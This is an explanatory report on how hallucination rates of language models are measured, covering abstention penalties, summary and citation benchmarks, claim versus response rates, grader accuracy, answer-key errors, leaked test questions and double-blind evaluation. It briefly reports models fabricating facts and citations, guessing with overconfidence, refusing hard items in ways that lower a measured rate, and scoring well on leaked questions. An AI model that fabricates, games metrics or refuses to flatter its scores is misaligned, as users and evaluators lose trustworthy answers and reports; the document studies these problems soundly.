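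The scores for L = 0 with no rule stated are ordinary accuracy. The check lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it, even though it reduced wrong answers. Once the question included the rule, the check raised every score.

At L = 0, the rule required the model to always answer, so when its two answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of declining. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.73 under this rule, which means that a method for reducing hallucinations needn't lower accuracy if the model is told when to guess. The gain did not come from declining, which cannot improve accuracy.

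An ordinary hidden penalty was also enough to make the check worthwhile at L = 1, but the open rubric lets one model do well under both rules. Stating the rule helped even without the check. At L = 1, Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5 from 0.05 to 0.18.

The models were still far too confident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. They abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception, but not nearly enough.

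### Whether models follow the stated rule

Other experiments have found that models respond even less to penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues told eleven leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically declined less than 1% of the questions, even when the penalty was 100 points, and still got more than 10% wrong.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found much the same with penalties of up to 100, but they also asked the models how confident they were. On Humanity's Last Exam, all ten models would have scored better at high penalties if a simple program had declined to answer for them whenever their stated confidence fell below the threshold. Some of this gain is less impressive than it sounds, because the program would probably have declined nearly everything for a model like GPT-5-nano,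 whose confidence averaged 51% when the threshold at a penalty of 10 is 91%. Still, the models' stated confidence contained useful information that they didn't use when deciding whether to answer.

The wording of the instruction can matter more than the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of small open models with the rule from the *Nature* paper. At a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed the abstention rate, which even fell slightly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that an instruction written for GPT-4o had so little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B that the researchers generated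 20 paraphrases to find one that worked.

Frequent abstention doesn't necessarily mean that a model is responding to the risk of an error. The test should at least repeat the same questions at several thresholds and check whether abstention rises with the threshold. Moon also recommends looking at which questions a model declines, since declining at random gains nothing.

It isn't clear why the four models in the *Nature* experiment responded more than the others. Moon's models were much smaller, and the other two experiments on leading models used mathematics and exam questions, with different instructions. The leading models named in these papers date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

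Even a model that follows a stated threshold perfectly may not help most users, because they seldom state one. Someone asking a chatbot about a drug dose, for example, doesn't specify a nine-point penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and say that ordinary questions, scored by how serious each error is, could test whether a model infers the stakes without being told, though they expect such a test to be hard to build. A business could put a threshold in its system prompt, but given Moon's results, it should check whether the threshold has any effect.

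### Hedged answers and stated confidence

All these scores depend on sorting responses into correct, incorrect and abstained, but many sensible responses don't fit these labels. "I think it was 1912, but I'm not certain" contains both an answer and a warning. "Sometime in autumn" may be true but less specific than the question required. A model can also leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant. OpenAI's preprint calls the three labels a "false trichotomy" and defends them only as an improvement on two labels. Ravikumar adds that the labels have no clear equivalent for long answers and conversations, because a model's confidence can vary from one sentence to the next.

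One way around the problem is to have the model attach a percentage to each answer. The model is well calibrated if answers it marks as 80% certain are right 80% of the time, and the same holds for every other percentage. Calibration error measures how far a model is from this. It concerns confidence in an answer, whereas δ in the pretraining theorem concerns how often a model produces particular statements.

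Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues reviewed the test, this error was above 70% for most models. They use two extreme cases to show that calibration error is not a hallucination rate. A model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while one that answers every question correctly with 0% confidence has an error of 100% even though it never hallucinates.

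A model that is always wrong is perfectly calibrated if it marks every answer 0% certain. The percentage would warn users not to take the answers as fact, but a chatbot may not display it, and users may ignore it. A low calibration error is still useful to a business that can act on the percentages, for instance by sending every answer below 90% to a person for review.

### Which tests have adopted penalties

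Ravikumar lists two benchmarks that now take abstention into account, AA-Omniscience and the FACTS leaderboard. AA-Omniscience doesn't have a full open rubric because its instructions don't mention the one-point penalty. The FACTS leaderboard reports both a model's accuracy and how often it hedges.

Both are specialist tests of factual reliability. Kalai and colleagues think a few such tests will have little influence while the best-known benchmarks still reward guessing. Ravikumar's list includes no established general benchmark that has changed its scoring. One likely reason is that new scores would not be comparable with old ones, so he suggests publishing both for a while.

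Rewarding abstention could also hide unequal service. A model that answers medical questions poorly in Swahili is right to decline more of them, but an overall score wouldn't show that Swahili speakers were getting fewer answers. Ravikumar therefore wants benchmarks to report abstention separately for each language and group, together with accuracy on the questions the model attempted. If a model declines more often in Swahili on equally difficult questions, but is just as accurate when it answers, it is probably too cautious.

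## Checking summaries, long answers and real conversations

A summary or a page of medical advice can't be marked against an answer key with one name or date, so test makers use three other procedures. They compare a summary with its source document, split an answer into single claims and look each one up, or collect prompts like those of real users and have a grader look for errors in the replies. Measured rates depend heavily on the procedure. Without web search, the best GPT-5 models got about 1% of their claims wrong on one test of long answers, while GPT-5-thinking had a hallucination rate of 65% on another.

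### Summaries of a supplied document

For its leaderboard, Vectara gives every model the same articles and instructions. The model must write a summary that uses only the information in the article, draws no inferences and is at most a fifth as long as the original. If the text is unreadable or has too little content, the model should reply only that it cannot summarize it.

A classifier called HHEM, short for Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, then compares each summary with its article and produces a score between 0 and 1. Vectara counts a summary as hallucinated if it scores below 0.5. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that are counted as hallucinated.

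The rate is therefore a share of summaries, not of claims. A summary with one invented job title counts the same as one that is mostly made up, and a long summary has more chances to fail than a short one. Vectara publishes each model's average summary length for context. But its hallucination rate doesn't depend on whether a summary includes the article's main points, so a model could get a low rate by writing two cautious sentences every time.

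Refusals don't count against a model's hallucination rate. Suppose a model summarizes 1,000 articles and HHEM flags 60 of the summaries, for a rate of 6%. If the model had refused to summarize the 100 hardest articles, which accounted for 30 of the flagged summaries, its rate would have been 30 out of 900, or 3.3%. Vectara therefore also publishes an answer rate, which in this example would fall from 100% to 90%. Its list of the 25 best models includes only those with an answer rate of at least 95%. That threshold would be too strict for a closed-book test, but here the model is given the article, so it seldom has a good reason to refuse.

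Vectara's original test had 1,000 short documents, mostly from a collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories, according to SourcePulse's *hallucination-leaderboard by vectara*. By late 2025, the leading models had such similar hallucination rates that the test could hardly distinguish them, so Vectara replaced it. The new set has 7,731 articles in fields such as law, medicine, finance and sports. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens (the chunks in which models process text), or very roughly 24,000 words. About half are simple, like a personal account of panic attacks, and the rest are complex, like a page from a technical manual explaining which pins set a device's boot mode.

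Hallucination rates were much higher on the new articles than on the old ones. The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* reported a rate of 1.4% for GPT-5 at its high setting on the old articles, where Finix-S1-32B had 0.6% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.7%. On the new articles, GPT-5's rate was above 10%, at least seven times as high. The lowest rate on the new list was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A web page that gives GPT-5's hallucination rate as 1.4% is therefore using the result from the old test.

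Harder articles are probably the main reason for the rise, since Vectara found higher rates for longer and more complex articles within the new set. But Vectara also rewrote the instructions to the models. The *Hallucination Leaderboard* names HHEM-2.1 as the grader for the old rankings, while the company describes the new grader only as its commercial version of HHEM.

Several models known for strong reasoning did badly on the new articles. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Vectara doesn't explain why, but these models may add more conclusions of their own, which the instructions forbid. For example, if an article says a shop opened in 2019 and closed three years later, a strict grader could flag a summary that says it closed in 2022, even though that is correct.

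The test counts even a true addition as a fault, as with the corrected date in the Eiffel Tower leaflet. HHEM can also misclassify a summary, and *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduces another Vectara grader, FaithJudge, partly for that reason. Outsiders can't recheck the summaries on the leaderboard against the articles, because Vectara keeps the articles private. The company also sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations, so it benefits if customers believe hallucinations are a serious problem.

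### Summaries that say too little

A summary can be faithful to its source and still be useless, so Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark also checks whether the answer meets the request. It has 1,719 tasks, about half of them public, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). Each task combines a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. People wrote the requests, which include summaries, questions and rewriting but no creative writing or mathematics.

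*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) uses grader models that disqualify any response that doesn't fulfil the request and accept the others only if the document fully supports them. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told only that the company faced challenges that quarter which affected its revenue. A test that checked only for unsupported claims would accept this reply, but FACTS Grounding counts it as inaccurate because it gives none of the reasons.

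The final score is the percentage of responses that pass both checks, averaged over two graders. A response of any length fails if it contains one unsupported claim. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, but its hallucination rate may be lower than 31% because some of the responses that failed may only have been too vague.

The ranking also differs from Vectara's. Gemini 3 Pro missed Vectara's top 25 but came fourth of the 15 models in FACTS Grounding. Asking for a useful answer may help models that write fuller ones, though the two tests differ in too many other ways to be sure. The graders, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, might also affect the ranking, since grader models tend to favour their own answers. The four best models all came from Google or OpenAI, but the two worst, o3 and o4-mini, are also OpenAI models.

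Changing the grader can change scores even when the tasks stay the same. In the first version of FACTS Grounding, Gemini 2.0 Flash was an early leader with 83.6%. For the second version, Google kept all the tasks but replaced the graders and their instructions. The best score was then 74.2%, from the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stricter grading seems the most likely explanation, since newer models would normally do better on the same tasks.

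FACTS Grounding is one of four FACTS tests. Among the others, FACTS Multimodal has about 1,500 questions about images, FACTS Parametric has 2,104 closed-book questions with answers in Wikipedia, and FACTS Search has 1,884 questions that a model may use a search engine to answer. The table shows the percentage of responses rated accurate on each test for five models. Google averages the four results into a single FACTS Score.

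| Model | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.3 | 41.5 | 16.0 | 67.9 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 | 34.5 | 20.5 | 66.2 |

The image test is strict in much the same way as FACTS Grounding. People wrote a list of facts for each image, and a response must cover the essential ones without contradicting any fact on the list, the image or common knowledge. One model's description of an alphabet mural included all four essential facts but failed because it placed the artist's signature inside the mural in white letters, when the name is below the mural in black.

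AA-Omniscience left open whether a model that knows little but often declines to answer works well with a search tool, and the search results help answer that. GPT-5-mini declined 68% of the closed-book questions and o4-mini only about 11%. With search, they answered nearly the same share of questions correctly, but GPT-5-mini was wrong on about 10% of all questions and o4-mini on about 27%. GPT-5-mini declined most of the rest. In this pair, at least, the model that was more cautious without search also gave fewer wrong answers with it.

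### Splitting a long answer into claims

When there is no document to compare an answer with, a grader has to look for evidence elsewhere. Checking a whole biography at once is impractical, so researchers split the answer into single claims. For example, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won two Nobel Prizes" becomes three claims, about the place, the year and the prizes. They usually report the share of checked claims that are false or unsupported.

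FActScore, from 2023, applies this method to short biographies. LongFact, from 2024, has questions that need detailed answers about a particular thing, such as a person or place, or about a broad concept. Its grader, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), first extracts claims that make sense on their own, so "she won it twice" becomes a sentence that names her and what she won. For each claim, a language model then writes a Google query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query. After five rounds, the model decides whether the results support the claim.

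SAFE checks claims against only the short snippets that appear in search results, not the full pages. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HalluHard* that this can cause mistakes in both directions. A true figure from a footnote deep in a report may not appear in a snippet, so SAFE marks it as unsupported. A false claim can pass if an ambiguous snippet seems to confirm it. SAFE works well for facts that are easy to find in an encyclopedia, but less well for specialist ones.

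Claim-level checking also doesn't account for omissions. A model that writes five safe sentences about a person can have a lower error rate than one that writes thirty informative ones, so the rate has to be read alongside the number of claims.

OpenAI uses both sets of questions with its own grader. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the o3 model lists the factual claims in a response, then other copies of o3 look them up on the web in batches of ten and mark each as true, false or unsure. OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* put the error rate of gpt-5-thinking on FActScore at 3.7% without web access and 1.0% with it. HumanProgress notes that on the LongFact questions about people and places, GPT-5 got 0.8% of claims wrong with web access and o3 got 5.1% wrong.

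These low rates come from questions about subjects with plenty of material on the web, so GPT-5 may make things up more often on other subjects. HumanProgress also mentions an outside test of scientific literature reviews in which GPT-5, without internet access, got 39% of its citations wrong. That was about half as many as GPT-4o, but still too many for researchers to rely on its citations.

### Following the citations in HalluHard

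Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to test long answers and to be difficult even for strong models with web search. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each about law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. One asks whether a witness in an assault trial may testify about the defendant's travel plans. Another asks for five libraries in the programming language Scala that do a particular job.

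Each question starts a conversation in which a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so the model being tested gives three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

In law, research and medicine, a grader takes up to five claims from each answer. For each claim, it searches for the cited source, downloads web pages and PDF files, and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. The grader then checks whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim, and can search again if it can't decide. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

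In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited the right paper for SimpleQA but described the test as covering time-sensitive knowledge, while the paper requires answers that don't change over time. Someone who only checked that the paper existed would have accepted the claim.

Programming answers need a different procedure, because a function that seems not to exist may be defined a few lines earlier. The grader reads the whole answer and looks for software packages, functions or settings that don't exist. An answer with even one invented item counts as a hallucination.

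The table shows the hallucination rates of two models, in percent.

| Model | Web search | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | No | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Yes | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

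Search lowered hallucination rates a lot in research and medicine, but rates rose slightly for GPT-5.2-thinking in law and Claude Opus 4.5 in programming. Among the other models tested without search, the average rate ranged from 58.8% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off to 85.1% for GPT-5-nano.

The averages are hard to interpret because three of the four columns are shares of claims, while the programming column is a share of whole answers. They are useful for ranking models on this test, but they don't give the chance that a particular claim or answer is wrong.

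A correct statement about a drug counts as a hallucination if the guideline it cites doesn't contain it, so a rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of what the model wrote was false. This definition suits a lawyer or doctor who will rely on the citation, but it gives a higher rate than counting only false statements would. The questions are also deliberately obscure. For example, half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations.

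Search mostly removes invented sources. On the research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 cited a wrong or nonexistent source for 38.6% of claims without search and 7.0% with it. GPT-5.2-thinking's rate fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but even with search, 51.6% of its claims had content the source didn't support. Fan and colleagues think one reason is that models with search often couldn't open the PDF files they found. Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers, which may be why Claude made fewer unsupported claims. A working link is therefore weak evidence that the sentence before it is right.

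Errors also carried over from one answer to the next. In tests that required citations, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer came up again later, and hallucination rates rose over the three answers. Rates fell in programming, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower. Someone who notices a false citation early in a conversation may do better to start a new conversation.

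More reasoning didn't reliably lower hallucination rates. In law, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with reasoning switched off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. At higher settings both models cited more sources and made more claims, which gave them more opportunities for error.

In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked the models 350 short questions, some about obscure artworks and papers and others about ones they had invented. The models were more likely to decline to answer questions about the invented ones. The researchers suggest that the training text contains some information about an obscure paper, enough for a model to attempt an answer but not enough to get it right. If so, asking a chatbot about things that don't exist is a poor way to test it, because it may pass and still be unreliable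 about things that do.

### Why longer answers contain more errors

A claim rate is the share of claims that are wrong, and a response rate is the share of whole answers with at least one error. They can differ enormously for the same model. If a share p of claims is false and errors are independent, the chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one false claim is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 2% of claims false:

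| Claims in the answer | Chance of at least one false claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 30 | 45% |
| 100 | 87% |

If a model gets 2% of its claims wrong, almost half of its 30-claim reports would contain an error, even though the 2% rate makes it sound reliable.

Errors in real answers aren't independent. A model that has little information about a person will probably get several facts about that person wrong, and an early mistake about a date may lead to more mistakes. If 100 answers have 30 claims each and 60 of all the claims are false, the claim rate is 2%. Those false claims could be spread across 60 answers, one in each, or they could all be in two answers about people the model has little information about. The response rate could be anything from 2% to 60%, so the claim rate alone isn't enough to calculate it.

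Which rate is more useful depends on how people use the answer. The claim rate is more useful to someone who looks up one fact in a long reply. A company that sends replies to customers without checking them needs to know the response rate and how serious the errors are.

### Prompts like those of real users

All these tests use questions written or generated for testing. Developers can better estimate everyday errors from records of what people type into their chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes a test on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The models could search the web, as ChatGPT normally can. A grader model, also with web access, extracted the factual claims from each reply and looked for major and minor errors.

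OpenAI calculated both a claim rate, the percentage of claims with any error, and a response rate, the percentage of replies with at least one major error. The claim rate was 9.6% for gpt-5-main, the faster GPT-5 model, and 12.9% for GPT-4o, according to iThinkDifferent's *ChatGPT-5 shows fewer hallucinations but still makes mistakes*. It was 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking and 12.7% for o3.

The 9.6% is a share of claims, not responses. CCStartup's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) misread it as meaning that roughly one in ten responses could contain hallucinations. If errors were independent, a reply with ten claims would have a 64% chance of containing at least one. The real share is probably lower, since errors cluster. OpenAI's launch statement, quoted by TechInformed, was also loosely worded. It said GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain "a factual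 error", but the matching result in the system card, a fall of 44%, counts only major errors.

For its GPT-5.2 release, OpenAI again published rates on prompts designed to resemble ChatGPT conversations. AIgazine reports these:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

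The response rates are six or seven times the claim rates, which is about what one would expect if each reply contained around seven independent claims. The replies may contain that few, or they may contain more, with errors that cluster in the same replies or are too minor to count towards the response rate.

GPT-5 Thinking has a claim rate of 1.1% here, but gpt-5-thinking had 4.5% in August 2025. OpenAI sometimes updates models after release and warns that later figures may differ slightly from those at launch. But this difference is fourfold, so the prompts, the grader or the definition of an error probably changed as well. Readers can compare rates within one table but shouldn't compare them across system cards.

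Some later announcements gave only relative improvements. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on questions about medicine, law and finance. That could mean a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%, a difference that would matter a great deal to a hospital.

### Conversations that users complained about

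By GPT-5.6, OpenAI had switched to testing on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. This is the only test in the hallucination sections of the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and was much less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. It reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol, with the largest gains at very low reasoning settings.

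The prompts are real but not typical, because OpenAI collected them from conversations in which users had reported errors. Users can report only the errors they notice, and an invented court case can be harder to spot than a wrong capital city, so the test probably contains too few of the most convincing hallucinations.

The selection can also favour newer models. Suppose two models each get 10 questions out of 100 wrong, but not the same 10. If a tester uses only the questions that the older model got wrong, that model will score badly and the newer one will score well. OpenAI says only that the reports came from users of "prior models". If many of those users had GPT-5.5, part of Sol's advantage comes from the choice of questions. The bias would be largest for repeats of the reported error, which is also where Sol improved most. The test is still a reasonable way to check whether known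 mistakes have gone away.

The GPT-5.6 system card includes another estimate, closer to ordinary use. OpenAI took users' conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write the next reply, and used a grader to count several kinds of misbehaviour, including fabricated facts. To test the accuracy of such forecasts, OpenAI also made them for GPT-5.5 and compared them with the model's actual rates. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

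OpenAI describes the overall rate of fabricated facts as very low but cautions that the grader for this category is less precise than others. The grader relies on the model's written reasoning, so it is more likely to catch deliberate fabrication than honest mistakes. The rate of false statements could therefore be much higher than the rate of fabricated facts.

### What outsiders can't verify

In its tests on real conversations, OpenAI chooses the conversations, runs the models, supplies the grader and publishes the results. Outsiders can't see the prompts or replies, so they can't check whether the sample resembles ordinary use, which errors the grader counted as major, or whether OpenAI trained the model on similar conversations. OpenAI has a good reason to keep the prompts private, since people tell chatbots about their health and families, and removing names doesn't always make a conversation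 anonymous. But it could publish the number of conversations, the mix of topics and the average number of claims per reply without compromising privacy.

Scores also depend on the settings used. OpenAI notes on its launch page for Astra that scores are the maximum at any reasoning effort, and Forlini reports that the company acknowledges most ChatGPT users may get different results. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told her that score changes shortly before a launch are normal, but that companies should explain what changed in the test whenever they revise a figure.

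OpenAI's results on LongFact and FActScore are easier to check because the questions are public and the GPT-5 system card includes the grader's instructions. Another laboratory could run the same questions and compare its error rates with OpenAI's. This would help show how often GPT-5 is wrong about notable people and well-documented topics, but not how often ChatGPT is wrong in real conversations.

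## How far the grader, the answer key and the sample can be trusted

A hallucination rate can be wrong because the grader mislabels answers, the answer key contains mistakes, the model has already seen the questions, or the sample is too small. Most of these faults leave signs that a tester, and sometimes an outsider, can look for.

### Checking graders against people

Researchers usually check a grader by having people label the same answers. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this for summaries from Vectara's leaderboard, where a classifier compares each summary with its source. Eleven people, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, labelled 750 summaries that ten models had written of the same 75 passages. At least two people read each summary.

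The annotators chose from four labels. A consistent summary contains only what the passage supports. A benign hallucination goes beyond the passage but is true or reasonable, so a reader might welcome it. An unwanted hallucination contradicts the passage or adds something that is neither supported nor true. "Questionable" is for cases where careful readers could disagree. If a summary has several faults, the worst one decides its label.

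Hallucination rates and rankings both depend on which labels count. The table shows the rates for four of the ten models.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Unwanted, questionable or benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0% | 53.3% | 61.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 69.3% | 77.3% | 84.0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third place when only unwanted hallucinations counted. When benign ones counted too, it came seventh, with almost the same rate as Mistral-7B, a much weaker model.

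The rates are high because the researchers chose difficult summaries, on which five popular graders tended to disagree. The rates therefore don't measure how often these models hallucinate in ordinary summaries.

The human labels are uncertain too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the labellers' agreement was 0.75 for the clearest labels, "consistent" and "unwanted". Agreement was lower when borderline labels were included, and it was sometimes as low as 0 before the labellers discussed their disagreements. Some of a grader's apparent mistakes may therefore be the labellers' mistakes.

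Bao and colleagues compared the graders with the human labels using balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (the share of hallucinated summaries that a grader flags) and specificity (the share of faithful summaries that it passes). Ordinary accuracy can make a useless grader look good. If 90 of 100 summaries are faithful, a grader that passes everything is right 90% of the time. But its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as for tossing a coin, because its sensitivity is 0% and its specificity is 100%.

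The best grader, RAGAS, had a balanced accuracy of 62%. It is a program that splits a summary into smaller statements, and here it used GPT-4o to check them. Two versions of Vectara's own grader, HHEM, got 55% and 52%. Most graders erred mainly by marking unwanted hallucinations as consistent.

These results are partly due to the researchers choosing summaries based on disagreements among five graders. If two graders disagree on every summary in a set, one is wrong each time, so their accuracies on that set must average 50%, however good they are on other summaries. One of the two HHEM versions was among the five graders, so it was almost bound to do badly.

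Vectara's leaderboard, which used HHEM on a wider set of summaries, also ranked the ten models much as the human labellers did. When questionable summaries were counted as hallucinated, the two rankings differed in the order of only five of the 45 pairs of models. A grader can miss many hallucinations and still rank models fairly well, as long as it misses them about equally for every model.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge, a later grader from Vectara in which a language model reads other summaries of the same article, along with the errors that people marked in them, before judging the new summary. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 84%.

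That isn't directly comparable with the 62% for RAGAS, because the two papers ran the test differently. Without labelled examples, o3-mini using the instructions from Google's FACTS Grounding got 58% in the FaithBench paper but 69% in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. It is fairer to compare the 69% without examples with the 84% with them. When the researchers used all the summaries and counted questionable and benign ones as hallucinated, the examples raised balanced accuracy from 65% to 78%.

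FaithJudge can catch changes that few readers would notice. In one case, a news report about an explosion at a chemical plant called a substance "reportedly carcinogenic", and a summary by Grok 3 left out "reportedly", which turned an allegation into a fact. The report also said the plant was originally going to be in the city of Xiamen, while the summary said it moved from there.

FaithJudge still tends to flag too few hallucinations. It also needs human-labelled summaries of every article in the test, so it works for a fixed set of articles, but a company would have to label some summaries of each new document before using it.

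### Correcting a rate for grader errors

Someone who knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity can estimate the true hallucination rate from the observed one:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a share r of the answers is hallucinated, the grader correctly flags sensitivity × r of all the answers and wrongly flags (1 − specificity) × (1 − r) of them. The observed rate is the sum of the two, and solving for r gives the formula.

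Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 is used to measure two models, and the observed hallucination rates are 15% for model A and 20% for model B. Model A's true rate is (0.15 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 7.1%, and model B's is (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 14.3%. B's true rate is twice A's, although its observed rate is only a third higher.

Out of 1,000 answers from model A, about 71 are hallucinated, and the grader catches 57 of them. It also flags 93 of the 929 sound answers. A person who read the 150 flagged answers would notice the false alarms, because most of those answers have nothing wrong with them. Missed hallucinations are harder to find. Only about 14 of the 850 answers that the grader passed contain one, so a person could easily read 50 of those and find none.

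This grader would give even a perfect model a hallucination rate of about 10%, all of it false alarms. If a model's observed rate were 8%, the formula would give a negative result. That would mean the grader's specificity on these answers is higher than the tester thought, unless the result was due to chance in a small sample.

The correction becomes unreliable when the grader is poor. The formula's denominator is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, which is 0.68 for a balanced accuracy of 84% but only about 0.25 for 62%. With the weaker grader, a chance error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of about four points in the corrected rate. At a balanced accuracy of 50%, the grader's flags contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

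The grader's error rates must also be the same for both models. If its specificity were 0.95 for model A and 0.90 for model B, A's corrected rate would be 13.3%, nearly the same as B's. Specificity could differ in this way if A comes from the same company as the grader, or if A writes shorter sentences that are easier to check. The best way to estimate sensitivity and specificity is therefore to have people label a random sample of each model's answers, including some that the grader passed. Estimates from FaithBench wouldn't be suitable, because its summaries are unusually hard to judge.

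A quicker check is to change one name or date in each of 50 accurate summaries and count how many of these errors the grader catches. Real hallucinations are often subtler, so the grader will probably catch fewer of them.

### Faults in the answer key

In a closed-book test, the measured hallucination rate also depends on whether the answer key is right. According to *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), the original SimpleQA has some incorrect reference answers and an unbalanced mix of questions. The verified version keeps 1,000 of the 4,326 questions, edits some of them, and gives the grader better instructions. One model's score on the original therefore shouldn't be compared with another model's score on the verified version.

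Errors in the answer key distort hallucination rates most for strong models. Suppose a model answers 950 out of 1,000 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines 40. If the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions not answered correctly, as in AA-Omniscience, it is 10 out of 50, or 20%. Now suppose the key is wrong for 28 of the questions that the model answered correctly. The model would be scored as having 922 correct answers and 38 wrong ones. Its measured accuracy would fall by less than three points, but its measured hallucination rate would rise to 38 out of 78, or 49%.

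When strong models from several companies agree on an answer that the grader marks as wrong, the answer key may be wrong. Someone still has to look up the fact, because the models learn from much of the same text and can share a mistake. An error is harder to spot when a model and the key both repeat it from the same web page, because the model's answer is marked correct and nobody has a reason to check it.

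A correct answer key can also become outdated. Cheng and colleagues avoided this in FACTS Parametric, Google's closed-book test, by using only facts that don't change and questions that specify a date, such as who was US president in 1995. If the question didn't give a year, a model that correctly named a new president would be marked wrong until the key was updated.

### Leaked questions

If a model has trained on a test's questions and answers, its hallucination rate on that test will be too low, and its rate on new questions may be no better than before. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares such a model to a student who has seen the exam paper in advance.

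Many test makers keep some of their questions private to keep them out of training data, which also makes leaks easier to detect. If a model does much better on the public questions than on private ones of the same difficulty, it has probably seen the public ones. In version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, models' scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated. But a high correlation can't rule out a leak that helped every model by the same amount, and the public questions were new at the time, so they had had little time to leak.

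Private test questions aren't completely secret. To test a commercial model, an outsider normally sends the questions to the company's computers and relies on its promise not to keep them. The company could instead give the outsider a copy of the model, but it would risk losing its most valuable property.

In August 2026, Google and several partners tried a third arrangement, described in OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Two outside evaluators, AVERI and the Singapore AI Safety Institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts. Both the model and the prompts stayed inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer. Google couldn't see the prompts or the replies, and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

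The pilot used a small, older model, and the enclave ran on Google's own cloud service, though Isaac and colleagues say both sides can verify cryptographically that their data stays private. The method also can't stop a company from training a model on similar questions it wrote itself.

### How many questions are enough

Even with a perfect grader and key, a rate depends on which questions happen to be in the test. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% margin:

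margin = 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n)

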